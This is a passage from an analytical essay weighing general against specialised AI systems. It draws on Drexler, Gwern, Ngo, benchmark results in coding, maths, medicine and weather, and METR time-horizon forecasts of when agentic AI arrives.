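This cycle also affects whether a market can reach a good general product, since early versions have to sell while they are still mediocre. Around 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, while the Hamilton Beach company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. If the home motor had improved fast enough, it might have become the standard motor for the whole house. But powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap ones stayed weak, so manufacturers gave each appliance its own. Nobody earned enough from the early general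 motors to develop one good enough for every appliance.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, with no need for a single agent that does everything. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) describes each service as delivering bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources and time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a future translation app that translates better than any human but does nothing else.

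The collection as a whole would be general because one of its services would be developing new services. If customers wanted something new, AI development tools would build it. Drexler concludes that all-purpose agents offer no compelling value, and that developers can best build broad capabilities by combining focused ones.

Automated development would make specialists much more competitive. If it cut the cost of the specialist in the break-even example from $2 million to $20,000, the firm would need only 2.5 million tasks at the original prices. But a system able to build a good service for almost any task would probably have much of the knowledge needed to do those tasks. Customers might have it do the work itself, unless the separate service was much cheaper to run or easier to trust.

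A service that performs one task can also draw on broad knowledge. Drexler points out that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation, and that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge. Someone could therefore sell a very general model as a translation service, and it would still be a generalist by the definition used here.

### Gwern's agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers the choice between tools and agents rather than between narrow and general systems. A tool gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an agent acts for them. Gwern argues that competition will favour agents, partly because customers want results. For example, people using a navigation app would rather be at their destination than have directions to it.

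Agents also avoid waiting for people. Suppose an AI system takes 90 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. If the system becomes 10 times as fast, the total falls from 100 minutes to 19, and approval takes more than half of that. If the system becomes 100 times as fast, the total is still almost 11 minutes. As the system gets faster, removing the person saves a larger share of the total time.

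People may eventually also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the play by choosing among the computer's suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

Gwern adds that agents will become better than tools even at giving advice, because they can choose what data to collect and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also match any tool by only answering questions, though the essay acknowledges that it must have learned when not to act. This argument leaves out the cost of mistakes. If approval costs $5 and prevents a $1,000 error 1% of the time, it prevents $10 in losses on average and is worth keeping. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the use of agents, but expects continued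 pressure to adopt them.

### Breadth and autonomy

Drexler's argument is mainly about breadth (how many kinds of task one system performs), while Gwern's is about autonomy (how much a system does without human approval). A system can have either property without the other.

| | People act on its output | It acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A program that suggests chess moves | A high-speed trading program |
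| Broad | A chatbot that answers questions on any subject | An assistant that carries out many kinds of project |

High-speed trading shows that competition can remove people from decisions without making the system more general. Drexler's services can include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. A market of narrow agents could therefore be consistent with both predictions.

The two writers disagree more directly about who makes the important decisions. Drexler claims that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This has some support, since a company that takes six months to buy a competitor loses little by having its directors spend a day on the decision, though a trading firm that needs an answer within microseconds can't wait for a person to decide. Strategic mistakes can also be very expensive, which makes human review more valuable. But if AI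 judgement becomes clearly better than the directors', their review could do more harm than good, as human review did in chess.

Autonomy may still increase the demand for breadth. Suppose a narrow agent has a 95% chance of handling each step of a 20-step project. If the steps are independent, it finishes only 36% of such projects without help. A person using a narrow tool can take over when something unexpected comes up, but an agent working alone has to cope or pass the step to another system. Agents need less breadth as passing work between them becomes cheaper and more reliable.

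### General models inside specialised products

A customer who buys a narrow product may be using a general system without knowing it. In 1969, the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip to run a calculator. Intel decided to make a general processor, the 4004, and program it to work as a calculator. The 4004 was the first general processor sold on a single chip. Busicom got its calculator, and other customers could adapt the same chip by changing its software.

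AI companies can divide the work in the same way. A developer trains a general model and sells access to it. Other firms add instructions, connections to records, and checks on the results to make products for lawyers, shops or hospitals, and these products can be as narrow as customers want. Suppose making such a product costs a firm $50,000, while building its own model would cost $2 million. The firm has to pay for each task the general model performs, but it benefits when the price falls and can switch when a better model appears.

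The market then rewards companies for building general models, since a single investment serves many products, but for specializing the products themselves, where knowing one group of customers matters most. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a home computer trail the best models by a year or less. A company therefore can't rely on a fixed level of ability for long. It has to keep improving its models or do better at something else, such as integrating them with customers' other software.

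A general system can depend on specialised hardware. In 2013, Google estimated that three minutes of voice search per person per day would require it to double its data centre capacity. It responded by designing the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that handles only neural networks. A language model that can write poetry and debug code may run on chips like these, which are useless for most other software. Neural networks all rely heavily on the same few kinds of calculation, so one specialised chip can serve a broad range of uses.

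Specialised models have the best prospects where the workload is huge and stable, or where a device has too little power or memory for a general model. In phones, for example, specialised circuits save battery power, which is largely why general processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip by 2018, even though the phone as a whole could do more than ever.

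## Have general or specialised AI systems won so far?

Since about 2023, general models have overtaken many specialised ones on tasks posed in words, such as exam questions and programming problems. Specialised models still do better on many tasks based on measurements, such as forecasting the weather or predicting protein shapes. Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret, because many recent specialised models are general models with extra training in one subject, and companies often test their own products.

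### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report, describes the strategy its engineers built for the contest. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs and grouped the ones that gave identical outputs on invented test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

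The system scored 213 points, which put it in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156, so the strategy added nearly 60 points.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more general successor, without any contest-specific strategy. Out of about 1,000 programs, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had learned to write a slow but simple program and check its faster one against it, which replaced part of the hand-built strategy. On the contest site Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full strategy.

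But o3 also had much more training, so the comparison doesn't show that specialising is useless. Extra programming practice and the hand-built strategy had together raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, though the next general model passed that within months.

A specialised system set the record in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra was trained further on solutions to contest problems. During IOI 2026, the specialised model wrote at least 200 programs per problem in each of five rounds, submitted ten, and used the scores to guide the next round. It earned 535.4 points. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, earned 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

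This is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks. GLM-5.2, the general model that produced the training solutions, earned 66.0% of the points on the 2025 problems with one attempt at each, while the specialist trained on those solutions earned 59.4%. Ficek and colleagues don't report how GLM-5.2 would do with five rounds of feedback, so the repeated attempts may explain the record better than the specialised training. Changes made for the 2026 contest also made little difference. Five later runs with the team's standard procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

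The team's smaller model is better evidence for specialised systems. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while Nemotron-3-Ultra uses 55 billion.

| One attempt per problem | Small model before training | Small model after training | General Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 (share of points) | 21.7% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| ICPC 2025, a university contest (share solved) | 16.9% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
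| LiveCodeBench Pro (share solved) | 17.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

The small specialist roughly matched a general model that needs about 18 times as much computation per token. Most of the specialist's improvement came from imitating a larger general model, so small specialists of this type depend on someone first building a good general model.

### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics followed a similar course. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and people had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved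 its problem within 19 seconds, but some solutions took up to three days, whereas students work in two sessions of 4.5 hours.

A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 points within the students' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google had prepared this version for the olympiad by training it on extra proofs, giving it a collection of good solutions, and adding hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

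In 2026, general and specialised AI systems both achieved perfect scores on maths olympiad problems, so the olympiad can no longer show which is better. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score for dots-note-3.0, a large language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that an investor, Deedy Das, then tried the problems on three models from the general AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and one from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. All four scored 42, the maximum. Harder problems are needed to test whether the specialised system has an advantage, but a customer who needs olympiad-level mathematics no longer has to buy a specialised system.

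### BloombergGPT

An early specialist model in finance soon became outdated. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model with 50.6 billion parameters that it had trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compares the model with others on five public and 12 internal financial tasks, where it beat open general models of the time by wide margins. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a cheaper alternative, puts the cost of training Bloomberg's model at $2.67 million and warns that such a model can quickly go out of date because financial markets change rapidly.

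OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions about company reports, often requiring arithmetic, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly and GPT-4 answered 69% to 76%, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). People without financial training answered 47% correctly.

GPT-4 was almost certainly larger and more expensive to train, so the result is weak evidence of how the two approaches compare at equal size. That matters less to a bank, which can rent the general model. One test also can't settle the question for a whole industry. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reports that general models beat tuned ones on some tasks and failed on others. BloombergGPT could also write requests in Bloomberg's own query language, which few outsiders had reason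 to teach a model.

### Hospitals

The most detailed comparisons come from medicine, and their results are mixed. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, reported that GPT-4 with careful prompting scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 86.5% for Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested 12 models on three tasks that used hospital records rather than exam questions, and found that fairly small clinical models did substantially better than general models working from a prompt.

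Three years later, whether general or specialised models do better depends on the form of the patient records. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with specialised models trained on patients' outcomes. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for patients in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 50.

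| What the model sees | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' notes from the first 24 hours | 88.0 (GatorTron) | 90.8 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Structured records, specialist trained on all available patients | 94.3 (AdaCare) | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Structured records, specialist trained on very few examples | 80.0 (AdaCare) | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| 18 measurements on entering intensive care | 91.3 (XGBoost) | 87.4 (GPT-5.3 Instant) |

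The general models won on notes, even though GatorTron had trained on notes from the same collection. They lost on tables of measurements unless the specialist had very little data. Adding the tables to the notes could make a general model worse. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6 from discharge summaries alone but 92.0 when it also had the tables. Discharge summaries are written at the end of a stay and may reveal the outcome, so 97.6 overstates its ability to predict, but the drop still suggests that it handled the extra numbers badly.

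Kuo and colleagues also found that the general model estimated absolute risk poorly. With one prompt, it gave 62% of the survivors a risk of death above 50%. The example patients in that prompt had all died, which may have raised the model's estimates. Better examples might reduce the false alarms, but the general model also ranked patients less accurately than the specialised model with every prompt, including those without examples.

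Models that do well on clinical notes don't do well on every decision that hospitals base on them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from a New York health system and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested five tasks: predicting death, readmission, length of stay and the denial of insurance claims, and coding patients' other illnesses. Without further training on these tasks, both general and specialised models did poorly on all of them except predicting death.

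After such training, a one-billion-parameter Lang1 model scored 3.6 to 6.8 percentage points higher than general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same kind of training. It also did well at another health system, so it had not merely memorised one hospital's habits. Training on several of the tasks together improved performance on others, as it did for robots with the same kind of body. The best specialist was therefore fairly broad within its field.

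The two sets of results probably differ because medical textbooks explain why patients die, but not why an insurer rejects a claim or a ward keeps someone for an extra night. *MedJev* (2026), which tests a language model trained to make quick medical judgements, fits this explanation. It finds that models without task-specific training predict the severity of illness better than they predict hospital operations. A decades-old method that weights the words in a record beat the language model by 4.5 points at predicting stays of more than a week, because the older method had trained on the outcomes.

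### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, is probably the most famous success of a specialised system. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, using a network designed for that purpose. In a blind test in 2020, it achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other entrant.

Weather forecasting has a similar history. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather data. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A successor, GenCast, estimates the probability of different outcomes. It beat the leading conventional system for probabilistic forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

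All of these comparisons were with other scientific methods, not with general language models. Text contains little of the information in millions of protein sequences or decades of air-pressure readings, so better reasoning alone is unlikely to let a language model match the specialised systems. But a general agent can decide when it needs a protein's structure and run AlphaFold to get it, relying on the specialised system for the prediction.

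These specialised systems have also become broader. AlphaFold 3 covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. Microsoft's Aurora learned from many kinds of atmospheric data, and its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Breadth seems to help as long as the tasks depend on the same physics.

### The case for embracing specialisation

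Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each task than a system built for that task alone, because unrelated tasks compete for the network's capacity. They accept the *bitter lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins, but a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

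They propose aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Wasi (2026) argues in *Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization* that large general models are a bad fit for biomedical work because mistakes there are so dangerous.

The best reply is that this goal describes a general learner. On Chollet's account, a system that can quickly master any useful task is a generalist, even if it becomes a specialist each time it learns something. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system could match a protein specialist if it sent different tasks to different parts of its network, and they count that as specialisation. On this definition, a single model that every company used for everything could still confirm their thesis, so we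 can't use the thesis to predict whether customers will buy one model or hundreds.

They make a separate argument against today's dominant general models, which write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of an error that the model can't recover from, the chance of getting through n tokens is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 1% per token, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.004%. But GLM-5.2 earned two thirds of the points at IOI 2025 with answers that averaged about 86,000 tokens. Either such errors are extremely rare or, more plausibly, the model corrects most of them, as o3 did when it tested its own programs.

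The claim about unrelated tasks has better support, since it fits the results for Atari games and hospital measurements. It fits mathematics and programming less well, because general models caught up with specialists there while adding other skills. AlphaFold is also a convenient example, since general models eventually overtook other specialists, such as BloombergGPT and o1-ioi.

### What customers buy

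Most data on spending come from investors with a stake in the result, and the best-known surveys are more than a year old. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, reported in 2024 that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in their products. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology executives by Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in AI companies, 37% used at least five models, up from 29% a year earlier. Companies apparently preferred to combine several general models rather than train their own, perhaps because some were better at writing code and others were cheaper.

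Menlo Ventures estimated that companies spent about $19 billion on AI applications in 2025. About $8.4 billion went to products for any kind of office work, $7.3 billion to products for one department, such as programming tools, and $3.5 billion to products for one industry. These figures show demand for specialised products, but they don't establish demand for specialised models, because many of the narrower products run on general models.

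A company can also release one model as several products. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic separated customers by how far it trusts them and did not train a specialist model for either group.

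Sellers also divide general models by price. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, and sells two smaller models below it. In 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a *router*, a program that sent easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Both companies match models to the difficulty of a request more than to its subject. A router could also send requests to specialists, but it would have to identify which requests the specialists can handle.

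### Which tasks favour specialists?

| Feature of the task | Favours a specialist when | Favours a general model when |
|---|---|---|
| Data | There are many past outcomes to learn from, mostly recorded as measurements | Examples are scarce, or the information is in text |
| Volume | The same task recurs millions of times | Requests are few or varied |
| Speed | Answers must be fast or run on a small device | Customers can wait |
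| Privacy | The only suitable general models run on someone else's computers | The customer can run a good general model privately |
| Regulation | Approval requires a fixed, thoroughly tested system | Rules apply mainly to how people use the output |
| Rate of change | The task stays the same for years | The task or the available models change quickly |

Whether a general or specialised system does better seems to depend mostly on how much data is available for the task. A hospital facing a new disease might start with a general model, then switch to a specialised model once it has treated enough patients to train one.

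Even a team trying to set a record may trade some accuracy for speed. Before IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues compressed their model to write programs 3.7 times as fast. Its score on a single attempt fell by 6.6 percentage points, but it could make many more attempts in the time allowed.

Privacy used to be a stronger argument for specialised models. A hospital that couldn't send records to an outside company had to train a model small enough to run on its own hardware. Zhu and colleagues found that downloadable general models such as DeepSeek's did about as well as proprietary ones. A hospital with enough hardware can now use a general model and still keep its data private.

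Regulation still gives specialised systems an advantage in some fields. A program with 18 inputs and one output is much easier to test thoroughly than a model that accepts any text. Kuo and colleagues couldn't establish which version of GPT-5.3 Instant they had tested, because the website didn't show it. A hospital relying on the same website couldn't confirm that it was still using the model it had approved.

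Any list of winners is provisional because general models keep improving, whatever the task. A good protein-folding specialist can remain useful for many years, since the laws that determine how proteins fold will stay the same. But the specialists' lead on hospital measurements may already be smaller than the table suggests, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.3 Instant was a fast model rather than the best available when Kuo and colleagues used it in March 2026. Hospitals choosing a system now would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

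## What does this imply for when agentic AI arrives?

Agentic AI has partly arrived. Agents already finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they can't yet do most of the jobs that people do at a computer. How soon they can do those jobs depends partly on how far training in one kind of work carries over to others. If it carries over widely, developers need a limited number of training environments, but otherwise they may need one for almost every job.

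### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 Richard Ngo proposed two hypotheses about the environments that could train a general intelligence. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that general systems greatly outperform narrow ones in many environments, and that ordinary training in those environments produces general systems. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many tasks. Training would then usually produce only a collection of narrow skills, and developers would have to find out which special features an environment needs to train a general system.

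Both hypotheses concern whether a general solution is reachable as well as favoured. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Ngo's argument, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if a general system would score best in most environments, because the quickest improvement at every step of training could be another narrow trick.

Ngo's main evidence was that Go and StarCraft, like chess, turned out to be winnable without general intelligence. Ngo concluded that neural networks get very good at exactly what they receive feedback on. A general intelligence also has to handle tasks unlike any in its training, and developers have no direct way to reward a network for that.

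Humans became generally intelligent in an environment nobody designed for that purpose, which seems to support the "easy paths" view that suitable training environments are easy to find. One problem with this argument is observer selection, since we would find ourselves intelligent however rare such environments are. Another is Ngo's point that many features of our ancestors' lives may have contributed, including cooked meat, hunting in groups, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. If general intelligence needed all of them at once, developers could struggle to build an environment that works.

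Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which every animal of a given species gets as many neurons as a human, with no extra weight or energy use. Its body stays the same and only its brain evolves for about 100 million years, without contact with humans. If the easy paths hypothesis is right, many species should reach general intelligence. Ngo expected that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, because they live alone, gain little from language or can't handle complex tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so the prediction is a guess, but the setup separates the effect of the environment from the effect of brain size.

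### The replies and GPT-3

In 2020, Gwern Branwen doubted that a lack of environments was holding AI back. He argued that nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that agents still struggled with the Atari games they already had. Ngo accepted that researchers weren't short of environments yet, but asked what they would do with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck.

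The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that developers can skip a problem evolution faced. Language is useful only if others already use it, so the first steps toward it bring little benefit, whereas a network can start with all the text people have written. Byrnes thought GPT-3 had the wrong architecture rather than the wrong environment, and expected reasoning to require a different kind of algorithm.

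GPT-3 made both Shah and Ngo think easy paths were more likely, because it could do so much after training only on text. Hard paths had been one of Shah's main reasons for expecting AGI later than many colleagues did, so GPT-3 shortened Shah's forecast. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than expected, but still thought that training on text alone might not produce real reasoning. Ngo considered GPT-3's skill with language weak evidence, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, because both systems did well, arguably without being able to reason.

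### What has happened since

The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 kept GPT-3's basic architecture, the transformer, and developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This counts against Byrnes's diagnosis and partly supports Ngo's, because a second kind of environment produced much of what text prediction had not. But that environment was easy to find, since mathematics and programming come with ways to check answers.

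It doesn't follow that many environments lead to general intelligence. Among agents that learned from scratch, those from hide-and-seek and POET were specialists, and XLand's were general only within their simulated world. The broadest systems all began by training on text written by people, who already had general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis may therefore be true of environments in general, but the scarcity of suitable environments may have caused little delay because developers needed only one path and found it early.

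The hard paths hypothesis still matters for work that text and checkable problems don't cover well, such as choosing a research direction or running a project for months. Developers may need new environments for these skills, and they can't look up the right answers.

### The evolution anchor

Early forecasts mostly asked when developers would have enough computing power. The best known was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimated how much computation would be needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using several biological processes as guides. The most demanding was the *evolution anchor*, the computation in all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans:

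10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. The anchor leaves out the environment, which developers who wanted to repeat evolution would have to build or simulate. If simulating the world took 100 times as much computation as the brains in it, the total would rise to about 10^43 operations. With computing power growing fourfold a year, reaching that total would take about 3.3 years longer.

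Designing the environment could cause a longer delay. Nobody knows which features of the natural world mattered, and extra computing power doesn't help if the environment leads only to narrow skills. Yet in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo largely deferred to Cotra's report, recalling its median date as around 2045 or 2050.

Developers have since taken a route that needs far less computation. By 2025, the largest training runs that outsiders could estimate had used fewer than 10^27 operations, under a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor. Training on text gave the models much of what evolution and culture had taken so long to produce.

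### How transfer changes the date

Many newer forecasts extend a trend in what AI can do, which implicitly assumes that developers will keep finding suitable environments. To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work and developers can build 100 good environments a quarter.

| Assumption | Environments needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each environment covers only its own kind of work | 1,000 | 10 quarters |
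| Each also covers nine other kinds, with no overlap | 100 | 1 quarter |
| Each covers ten kinds at random, and the aim is to cover 99% of work | About 460 | 4.6 quarters |
| Each covers only its own kind, but output doubles every quarter | 1,000 | 3.4 quarters |

With wide transfer, the job takes one quarter instead of ten. The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because developers don't know in advance what each environment will cover, and many will overlap. In the last row, faster production makes up for much of the missing transfer. Production could be that fast now that language models can write environments for a few dollars each.

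The example treats every environment as equally easy to build. An environment for sorting invoices can give feedback in seconds, but one for running a business may take months to show whether a decision was good. A few kinds of work with slow feedback could therefore determine when AI can do everything, even if it can do 90% of work much earlier.

### Time horizons

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

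p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 6.8 hours and 95% of the time on tasks of about 1.4 hours.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that they doubled about every 135 days in 2025 and every 210 days historically. The table shows how long it would take to extend a 27-hour horizon at each rate.

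| Doubling time | To one working month (167 hours) | To one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 135 days | 12 months | 28 months |
| 210 days | 18 months | 43 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the best models would by mid-2030 have a 50% chance of completing a year-long software project. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The horizon was then growing about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same rate, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

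Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided the forecast had been much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27-hour estimate is close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

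*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that shifts a forecast by only about four months. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, and this possible bias remains untested.

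Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast that relies on the early part of the trend may be too optimistic about the later part.

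The larger uncertainty is whether time horizons in software predict anything about other work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's new tests that required judgement, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgement seems to be improving, though it lags behind their software skills.

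### Real research tasks

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, broken down by how long each task would take a person.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of these two ranges gives a rough time horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. But the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude because each month has only two data points, but they suggest that agents learned to attempt longer tasks faster than they became reliable at short ones.

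*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a similar conclusion. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam estimates from OpenAI's data. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success rather than 80%. With the 6.8 hours from the example above, the gap would still be about 34-fold.

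Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often depend on unwritten knowledge. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers assign could affect the figures.

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Differences in task length could explain some of this variation. But agents train heavily on programming, so a low score on one kind of programming is a reason not to treat all software work as a single skill.

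### Do benchmark scores share a general factor?

If one general ability explains most of the differences between models, progress on any benchmark is good evidence of progress elsewhere. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on standard benchmarks. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred to explain the differences with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both analyses predate reasoning models.

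The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, suggests that models' abilities are partly shared across subjects and partly specific to each. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The two models score similarly across subjects, but a single factor can't explain why each leads in a different one.

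Even a strong general factor would be weak evidence of transfer. Suppose that practising mathematics did nothing for programming, and vice versa, but developers spent twice as much on both for each new model. Scores in the two subjects would still rise together and produce a large general factor. Comparing models of the same age and cost would remove some of this effect. The experiments that train a model in one environment and test it in others are better evidence, because they change only the training.

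High scores also don't guarantee success at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

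### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

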